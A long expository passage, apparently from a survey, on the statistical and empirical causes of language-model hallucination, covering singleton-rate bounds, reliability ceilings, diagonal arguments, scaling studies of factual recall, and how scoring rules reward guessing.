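Measuring how much of a model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge would require the true probabilities of the next token, which nobody has. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. They ran LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training, and selected tokens on which the small model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They labelled a token knowable if the large model was almost certain of it, and treated it as unknowable if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one. The knowable tokens tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms.

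They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without running the large model. With equal numbers of each kind of token, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the best cutoff based on the small model's entropy. Without further training, the same probe was right 72% of the time on computer code and 80% on a question-and-answer site. So the small model's activations contain information about why it is uncertain, which its entropy alone does not reveal.

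The 85% figure is for an easier task than a practical system would face, because Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens on which the large model was only moderately uncertain. Including them lowered the accuracy to about 75%. A more basic problem is that the method labels a fact as unknowable if neither model has learned it, so it overstates how much uncertainty is irreducible.

Another of their tests needs no larger model. They inserted one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt, as if it came from another document, and then repeated the original text. They expected a model to copy the guess if it lacked the knowledge, but not if many continuations were reasonable. This worked moderately well for LLaMA (66% to 68% accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model), but was little better than chance for Pythia.

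Later researchers have extended this work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single run of the model instead of many sampled answers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trains probes on a model altered to be unsure of easy questions, then applies the probes to the original model on hard questions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues replaced the two labels with a continuous estimate of reducible loss for each context, based on the divergence between a model and a reference model.

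Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tracked the probability of the final answer through the layers of five models. This probability rose abruptly at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, which is less encouraging for simple detectors. However, more capable models may process uncertainty differently.

### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

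The best case for a limit on truthfulness comes from Majumdar, who defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes:

ceiling = I(X; Y)/H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the desired output. H(Y) is the entropy of the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much the prompt reduces that entropy. A model computes its answer from the prompt, and computation can't add information about Y that the prompt lacks, so no model, however large, can exceed the ceiling.

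Part of the gap between the ceiling and 1 comes from information that someone could add to the prompt, and the rest comes from matters of taste. The ceiling for a formal proof or a fully specified program is 1.

Whether this ceiling limits truthfulness depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the task is to name a river in a given country. There are 16 countries with 16 rivers each, no river is in two countries, and the answer key lists one river per country, chosen at random. The output has an entropy of 8 bits, since there are 256 equally likely rivers. Specifying the country removes 4 of those bits, so the ceiling is 50%. A model that has learned which rivers are in each country will name a correct river every time, even though its loss can't fall below 4 bits and it will match the answer key only once in 16 attempts on average.

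Majumdar's own bound on failure gives the same verdict:

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log₂ 2M)/(L log₂ V) − ceiling

M is the largest number of possible reference answers that a single output can match, L is the length of the output in tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. In the river task, suppose each name is one token and the 256 names are the whole vocabulary. If only the river in the answer key counts as correct, M is 1 and the failure rate must be at least 7/8 − 1/2, or 37.5%. If any river in the right country counts, M is 16 and the bound is 3/8 − 1/2, which is negative and so sets no limit.

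An ambiguous task with many acceptable outputs therefore has a floor on loss, but not necessarily on error. Many programs can pass the same tests, and a writer can describe a lake in thousands of ways without saying anything false. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) likewise notes that a model can know an answer and still give several valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased in several ways.

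Benchmark scores can make a loss floor look like an error floor. Majumdar compared the top scores on published benchmarks and found that the best models had bunched together well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks and on two ambiguous question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC. On maths benchmarks where the best models had bunched together, their scores were nearly perfect. This pattern fits the idea of a ceiling, but it doesn't show that the models were stating falsehoods. Majumdar also proves that if a task has several legitimate outputs and the grader accepts only one, chosen at random, an unchanged model's score will vary from run to run.

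Even when a question has several acceptable answers, a model may mislead the reader by presenting one as the only one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested models on facts about which reliable sources disagree, and even the strongest model gave all the documented accounts for only slightly more than half of the questions. Larger models and more reasoning both improved the results, so at least part of this failure is reducible.

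The ceiling does cause errors when a model has to state something the prompt leaves open. If a user asks "When is my sister's birthday?" and the model has no information about the family, any date it gives has about a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. It can avoid the error by asking for more information or saying it doesn't know.

The question "When was Napoleon born?" fully determines the correct output, so its ceiling is already 1, whether or not a particular model knows the date. Majumdar, however, places factual questions in general among the tasks whose ceiling is below 1 until someone supplies more context. A ceiling of 1 can't explain errors like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Any limit on truthfulness for questions with one settled answer would have to come from what a model can learn from its training data, and from whether it answers when it has not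 learned enough.

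## The case that some hallucination is statistically forced

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model can't learn it, because nothing else in the text determines the date. A model that still states birthdays as often as people do will therefore get some of them wrong. Several theorems derive minimum error rates from this observation, building on an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

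### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three local people once each. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next mention will be about somebody new. It divides the number of people who appear exactly once by the total number of mentions, which gives 3/10 here.

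To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the ten mentions at random. The other nine will include the same person unless we picked one of the three one-offs, which happens 30% of the time. The eleventh mention should name a new person about as often.

This fraction, called the singleton rate, is a share of mentions. Three of the five people (60%) appear only once, but they account for 30% of the ten mentions, so the singleton rate is 30%. Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate. Under a guarantee from Kalai and colleagues, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within 6 percentage points of the true value for 10,000 mentions and within 0.6 points for a million.

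### The first bound

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

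The proof assumes an idealised setting in which the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world. Each document states at most one arbitrary fact and contains no errors. The model writes without a prompt. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, and nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Kalai and Vempala call this last condition regularity.

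Calibration here applies to whole statements, whatever their wording. When a calibrated model gives about the same probability to a set of statements, the total probability it gives to all such statements matches their share of real text.

Now suppose that 30% of the facts people write about next never appeared in the training data. A calibrated model has to give about 30% of its own probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these are false, and nothing in the data separates them from the true ones, so about 30% of the model's statements will be false. In general,

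hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the model's probabilities depart from calibration. The small terms allow for bad luck in sampling and for lucky guesses. In the version that holds with 99% probability, they add up to 0.1 percentage points if falsehoods outnumber truths a million to one and the training data contains 100 million statements. Kalai and Vempala also prove a matching upper bound, so being nearly calibrated does not by itself force a model to hallucinate at a rate much above the singleton rate.

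The bound varies widely between kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch mentioned only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Most references to books and articles appear many times because authors publicise their work, so the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent them. Early chatbots were nevertheless notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

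### Using a model to judge statements

The later theory by Kalai and colleagues adds prompts, abstention and other kinds of error. It connects writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier: accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. If a calibrated model does badly at this test, it must also write many falsehoods:

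err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model's output contains an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible outputs, and the classifier's threshold is 1/|E|.

The classifier's error rate is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Half of its test items are true statements, sampled according to how often they occur in real text, and half are falsehoods chosen uniformly at random from all the plausible ones. The last term, δ, is the miscalibration at the threshold, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often those statements occur in real text.

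The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each falsehood is 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as large.

The classifier's other mistakes are true statements that it rejects. Suppose these make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 20% of its probability on statements below the threshold. The true statements among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

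If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The valid outputs are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier correctly rejects every wrong date but also rejects the right one, so err_iiv is one half. If writers always state the date, δ is zero, and the minimum error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

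A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. It would put all its probability on a reply that writers in this example never give, so δ would rise to 1 and the inequality would still hold.

Pretraining should make a large δ unlikely. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes when one scales the probabilities of all the accepted statements together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training that minimises the loss should find it.

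### What 20% singletons imply

For arbitrary facts, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on questions whose answers are missing from the training data. Because training never used those answers, the proof can treat them as if they were chosen at random after training finished, without changing the probabilities. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the share of such questions, so the minimum error rate is roughly the singleton rate.

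Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model with only pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is an approximation for very large datasets. The full theorem subtracts δ (the model's miscalibration), 2/364 (which reflects the number of possible dates), and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is 18.9% with a billion examples and 7.7% with a million.

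The error rate need not be much higher than this. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that, in the birthday case, gets at most about 20% wrong. It memorises every answer in the training data. On any other question, it abstains as often as writers do and otherwise picks an answer at random.

This model correctly answers every question whose answer appeared once in the training data. The errors that the theorem forces concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The theorem uses singletons, the birthdays that appeared once, only to estimate how often such people come up.

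The same construction explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove these errors. A calibrated model declines to answer a question about as often as writers do in that text, and this rate has little relation to whether the model has learned the answer.

The classifier inequality also covers errors that come from a weak model rather than missing data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It must give "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If those two prompts are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only choices, the model is wrong at least half the time. A model that can use more context has no such minimum, so these errors are forced only for a particular design. Invented references may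 also be errors of this kind.

### Whether a model hallucinates and how often

The bounds so far leave open whether a model could escape them by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, answer this with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, defined as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data.

If the training data contains no errors, it contains no false statements, so a model that hallucinates must be producing statements that are not in the data. With high probability, a model that produces such new statements also hallucinates. Any unseen statement to which the model gives some probability is almost certainly false, because true statements are rare and, under the regularity assumption, the model has no way to identify them. Giving up calibration therefore reduces hallucination only if the model also stops producing new statements.

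Das and Srivastava prove a separate theorem that sets a minimum on how often the model hallucinates. Suppose there are at most 1,000 truths, the training data leaves a million statements unseen, and the model gives 10% of its probability to the unseen ones. Then, with 99% probability, at least 9% of the model's output is false. They also prove a lower minimum that holds with even higher probability. A model that spreads the 10% over many unseen statements puts nearly all of it on false ones, and a model that puts it all on a single statement has almost certainly picked a false one.

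The new bounds don't include the size of the training data, so more data lowers the minimum hallucination rate only if it lowers the innovation rate. One of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds became useless once the training data was large enough, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination. They avoided this problem by adding a second regularity condition, which the new bounds don't need.

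These results depend heavily on what counts as true. In this framework, a statement is true if the source of the training text had some chance of producing it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it correctly worked out something that Wikipedia would never contain.

Das and Srivastava tried a looser definition in a small experiment. They trained models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. People and language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate, but this kind of test measures garbled text more than false statements.

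### Experiments with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested the bound directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They represented each film from the IMDb database as a list of six items, such as an actor, a director and a year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often each film was repeated in the data, then trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it.

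As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a hallucination rate this far below the singleton rate only because miscalibration also rose. The singleton rate was therefore a poor estimate of the hallucination rate, though it was a good guide to the direction of change. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied a lot between kinds of model and data, and they advise against treating the bound as an equation.

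They also lowered hallucination by deliberately making models less calibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about the facts in them, which left less probability for unseen statements. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight setups they tested. The result suggests that removing duplicates from training data, as developers usually do, may increase hallucination.

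Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested larger models on scientific problems. They first point out that the theory conflicts with the fact that models make discoveries. If truths are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a model has almost no chance of saying anything both new and true.

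They therefore assume a small "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates statements from it should produce about one discovery for every falsehood there, or one for every nine if the chance is 10%.

The main experiment trained two open models, with 12 billion and 20 billion parameters, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training sets were the same size but had different singleton rates. Here a singleton was a combination of chemical elements that appeared in only one training example. The test used materials that entered a public database after the training examples were collected.

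With 16 attempts per material, the larger model found 21.3% of the new materials when the training set had no singletons and 27.8% when it had only singletons. On held-out materials from the older version of the database, both correct new formulas and incorrect ones became more common as the singleton rate rose. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, miscalibration grew with the singleton rate and the gain in discoveries disappeared.

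This supports the idea that one-off examples push a model to go beyond its data, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucination. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a discovery only if the formula exactly matched the recorded one, so a formula they counted as wrong could have been a real material that also fitted the request. A combination of elements is also a broad pattern that helps a model with related materials, whereas knowing one person's birthday doesn't help it predict anyone else's.

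### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, uses a different argument to claim that any language model a computer can run must hallucinate, whatever its design or training, even with unlimited data.

The argument is based on the diagonal method in mathematics. We can number all possible computer models and all possible questions. We can then construct a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. There are always enough possible answers to do this. In that world, model 50 is wrong about question 50 and every later question. The same is true of any other model from its own number onwards, so every model is wrong infinitely often.

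No program can compute the correct answers in this invented world, since that program would itself be in the list. Xu and colleagues also have a version in which the answers are computable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the correct answers in this version are chosen separately for each model, so that any given model fails infinitely often on some computable set of them. Both versions choose the correct answers to make the models fail, but facts such as birthdays and capital cities are not determined that way.

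A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still very rarely give users a wrong answer. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but measure how often errors happen. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

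Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training examples, a suitable method can make the probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the true answers are. Their method memorises every short question in its training data together with its answer. They don't recommend using it, and it needs an impractical amount of data. An alphabet of 27 symbols gives about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of just 20 characters. But the proof still shows that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people see in practice, which must come from the data or the training method.

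Abstention weakens the diagonal argument further. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) points out that a model can always answer "I don't know", which differs from the correct answer but isn't a false statement. The argument works only if that reply counts as an error.

### Where deployed models depart from the assumptions

The statistical bounds are more relevant to real models than the diagonal argument, but they mainly describe models that have only been pretrained. Calibration is the assumption that most clearly fails for deployed models. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam found that further training made the model less calibrated, which is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' results on reinforcement learning.

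Without calibration, a model is no longer guaranteed to make many errors, though it still may. A model that answered from memory when it had learned a fact and abstained otherwise would make no errors about arbitrary facts, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, because people do write about facts it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues accordingly write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

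When search puts a document with the answer in the prompt, the answer no longer has to come from the training data. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a source it has been given, because a program that can check statements against the source can filter out the false ones.

Other departures from the assumptions make errors more likely. Real training text contains falsehoods. A model with limited capacity may fail to learn facts that appear once or even several times, while the calibrated model in the proof remembers them all. The theorem with prompts assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text does. If they ask about obscure people more often, the error rate will be higher than the singleton rate suggests.

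The regularity assumption can fail in ways that make errors less likely. For example, someone's nationality is often easy to guess from their name and place of work, even if no document states it. The bounds are therefore most convincing for facts like exact dates, which are hard to guess from related information.

### Why entropy does not appear in the bounds

The formulas for these minimum error rates include neither the entropy of text nor the fitted floor E. Suppose writers state every birthday in one fixed wording, then switch to choosing evenly among 16. The entropy rises by ln 16, or 2.77 nats per statement, but the number of people whose birthdays are missing stays the same, and so does the minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala build this into their definitions by treating all the ways of writing a fact as one statement.

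A model that perfectly predicts error-free text is perfectly calibrated and makes no errors, however high the text's entropy. Kalai and Vempala's "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" is consistent with this because its theorem is about models that learn from a limited sample. To match the true probabilities exactly, such a model would need the facts that the sample left out.

The forced errors are part of the reducible loss. If 20% of the birthdays in new text are missing from the training data, and each missing one adds 5.9 nats, the average loss per birthday rises by about 1.2 nats. Training text that included those birthdays would remove this loss. In Hoffmann's formula, it is part of the data term, B/D^b, which shrinks as the training data grows.

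The singleton rate should shrink too, though slowly. It estimates the chance that the next statement is about a new topic, which in Dębowski's toy language falls as 1/t^(1−β) after t statements. With β at about 0.8, ten times as much data would lower the rate by 37%, and a hundred times as much would lower it from 20% to 8%.

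## The case that scale keeps reducing factual error

Language models get many facts wrong that appeared in their training text. If this happens because the facts appeared too few times during training or the models lacked the capacity to store them, larger models and more training should keep removing such errors. The only errors that scale could not remove would then be those about facts missing from the training text. The singleton rate estimates the share of such facts.

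### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured storage capacity by training small models on biographies of invented people. They drew birth dates, universities, employers and other details at random, so a model could learn them only by memorising. Each person adds 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

They used a model's loss on these details alone to calculate how much it had stored. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a model that has stored nothing about a person has a loss of 16 bits on the date. If training lowers that loss to 1 bit, the model has stored 15 bits.

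Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Much larger models still get obscure facts wrong, and one likely reason is that the training data doesn't repeat those facts enough. Useless text makes the problem worse. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity to store useful facts seen 100 times fell 20-fold. With a special marker in front of the useful text, it fell only twofold.

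Experiments have found capacities both above and below 2 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits with random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for small transformers that memorised random labels.

Evidence from full-sized models also suggests that storing facts uses up model capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions about arbitrary facts at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token.

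Among models of the same size, newer ones showed no statistically significant gain in factual knowledge (an estimated 0.13 points a month), while scores on a test of scientific reasoning rose by about 2 points a month. Better training methods therefore seem to have improved reasoning much more than they improved the storage of facts.

The link between accuracy and model size is probably somewhat weaker than it looks. Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favours a smooth rise in accuracy with size. Even so, accuracy on the most obscure questions rose by only about 2 points per tenfold increase in size.

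### Size and topic frequency in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of model size and topic frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references the models returned. An automated service called SourceVerify scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online catalogues, raising the score for matches and lowering it for contradictions. Smith and colleagues then multiplied this score by a relevance rating to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

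Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other authors compared its results with those of human reviewers. The service's results matched 94% of 301 human ratings. In every mismatch, it had failed to confirm a real paper, so it never confirmed a fabricated one.

They fitted this formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

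P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a scholarly catalogue. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works. The size term is 2.73 and the topic term is 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 from their sum leaves 0.34, and the logistic function turns this into a quality of 0.58. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32 works, the topic term is only 0.69 and the predicted quality is 0.15. The same calculation gives these predictions for other sizes:

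| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Malaria prevention (13,463 works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

According to the formula, making a topic ten times as common helps about as much as doubling the size of the model.

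Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variance across the 16 models and 24 topics. Size alone explains 42%. Within single model families, the two variables explain 74% to 94%, but each of those fits covers only three to six models. Training also matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for Qwen3 8B.

Smith and colleagues base their explanation of the formula on superposition, in which a network stores more facts than it has dimensions by letting their representations overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, the others add noise. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.5% for 40,000. A larger model therefore has less noise, and a fact that appears more often in training has a stronger signal. The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds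 the noise.

If signal and noise both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is the sum of a size term and a frequency term, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues could not test those power laws separately, and they chose the logistic curve for convenience, so the fit is only weak evidence for the mechanism.

As expected, the larger model could correctly recall less-cited papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The weakest models mostly filled in a template. Of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

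### The long tail

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 for quality on climate change but only 0.43 on the rare topic of rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take a model with about 50 trillion parameters, but their formula gives about 33 trillion with its published constants. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the largest model in the fit, which had 405 billion parameters. They may also be too low, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture of experts and already scores below the 0.56 that the formula predicts for it on the rare topic.

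The rare topic may be harder for a reason unrelated to memory. A catalogue search found only 32 works on it, so a model asked for ten relevant references must name nearly a third of them. On climate change, the model can choose the ten papers it remembers best from more than a million.

The study is also observational. Nobody outside the developers knows how often each topic appeared in training, and the number of works is an imperfect substitute because new papers add facts as well as repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues left the closed models out of the fit because their sizes are undisclosed. An experiment that varied how often facts appeared at a fixed model size would be much stronger evidence.

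The models were instructed to provide only a list of ten references, which left them little opportunity to abstain. The scores therefore measure how much the models could recall, not how often they would state falsehoods if they were free to abstain.

### Errors that shrink at different rates

Some kinds of error have fallen much less with model size than others. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that doesn't exist. The table shows how often models went along with the request instead of pointing out the problem.

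| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent software and features | Nonexistent JavaScript (npm) and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

When a request mentioned dotenv-vault-lite, an invented package, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under that name.

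The difference makes sense if size mainly helps models store what the training text contains. Textbooks and lecture notes often state that a problem is impossible, but hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist. To reject a made-up package name, a model would need a nearly complete memory of the real packages, or would have to treat an unfamiliar name as a sign that the package may not exist.

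The comparison between these groups may exaggerate the benefit of size, because Dasu and colleagues compressed the models with up to 32 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter but ran the larger ones at full precision. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, compression to 4 bits cut storage capacity by more than half. Results also varied among the largest models. MiniMax-M3 complied with only half of the requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, but it gave no answer to 28 of the study's 361 prompts because it used its whole output allowance on reasoning.

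*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in questions about people, places and works. It asked 25 models for a short overview of a randomly chosen subject, including three specific facts. An automated check first compared the answer with a description of the subject. If the answer seemed to be about the right subject, a second check looked for the three facts.

Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91% for the larger proprietary models. Errors of detail fell much less, from about 52% to 27%. Larger models are therefore much better at identifying a subject, but they still get many details wrong or leave them out.

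This comparison probably understates how much accuracy on details improves. The second check covers only answers that pass the first, and larger models pass the first on more obscure subjects, whose details are harder to get right. The proprietary models differ from the small ones in training as well as size, and their sizes are undisclosed.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

For the strongest models, storing facts may no longer be the main problem, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the preceding passage and asked it to supply the missing part. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in different words and in both directions. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first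 gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

Some of the difference between storage and recall comes from the criteria. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Wikipedia is also a popular source of training text, so models may have stored far fewer facts from elsewhere.

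Even so, these results suggest that the strongest models lack varied restatements of facts in their training data more than they lack capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model that has seen a fact in only one wording may reproduce the text and still be almost unable to answer questions about it. More varied text about obscure subjects might then reduce factual error more than additional parameters would.

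Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that turning reasoning on let models answer simple factual questions they otherwise almost never got right. But when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that further reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

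Making a model's reasoning longer is much less useful than turning reasoning on. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models without access to outside sources and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. The model o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

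Much of the increase in errors came from questions that models had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for 95% of the new errors on the same set. In one case, the model first suggested that an event happened "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and fairly confidently gave the wrong year.

Reasoning can help a model recall information it learned in training, but no amount of reasoning can supply an arbitrary fact that the training text never contained.

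### Looking facts up

Search can supply information that a model lacks. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

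Retrieval therefore weakens any forecast based only on what a model can recall from memory. A model that can search a catalogue doesn't need tens of trillions of parameters to find papers on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for topics too rare for a model to recall. The extra parameters would matter mainly when a model has no access to a good source, or answers from memory without checking one.

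Even a perfect lookup catches only some errors. In the programming study, 47% of the hallucinated answers installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist, which a check against a package registry or a library's documentation could reveal. Another 43% used only real software and would run, but their comments or explanations described the code as doing something it could not do.

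## The case that hallucination is mostly a decision to guess

A model that lacks a fact states a falsehood only if it answers anyway. Lowering next-token loss does not stop it from answering, because minimizing that loss teaches a model to say "I don't know" only as often as people write it. On this view, most hallucinations are guesses the model could have withheld, and developers could prevent them by changing how they train and score models, even if the models learned no new facts.

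### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. That is better than 0 only if

p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes the confidence threshold for answering 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on any test that marks answers right or wrong and gives nothing for abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

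The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

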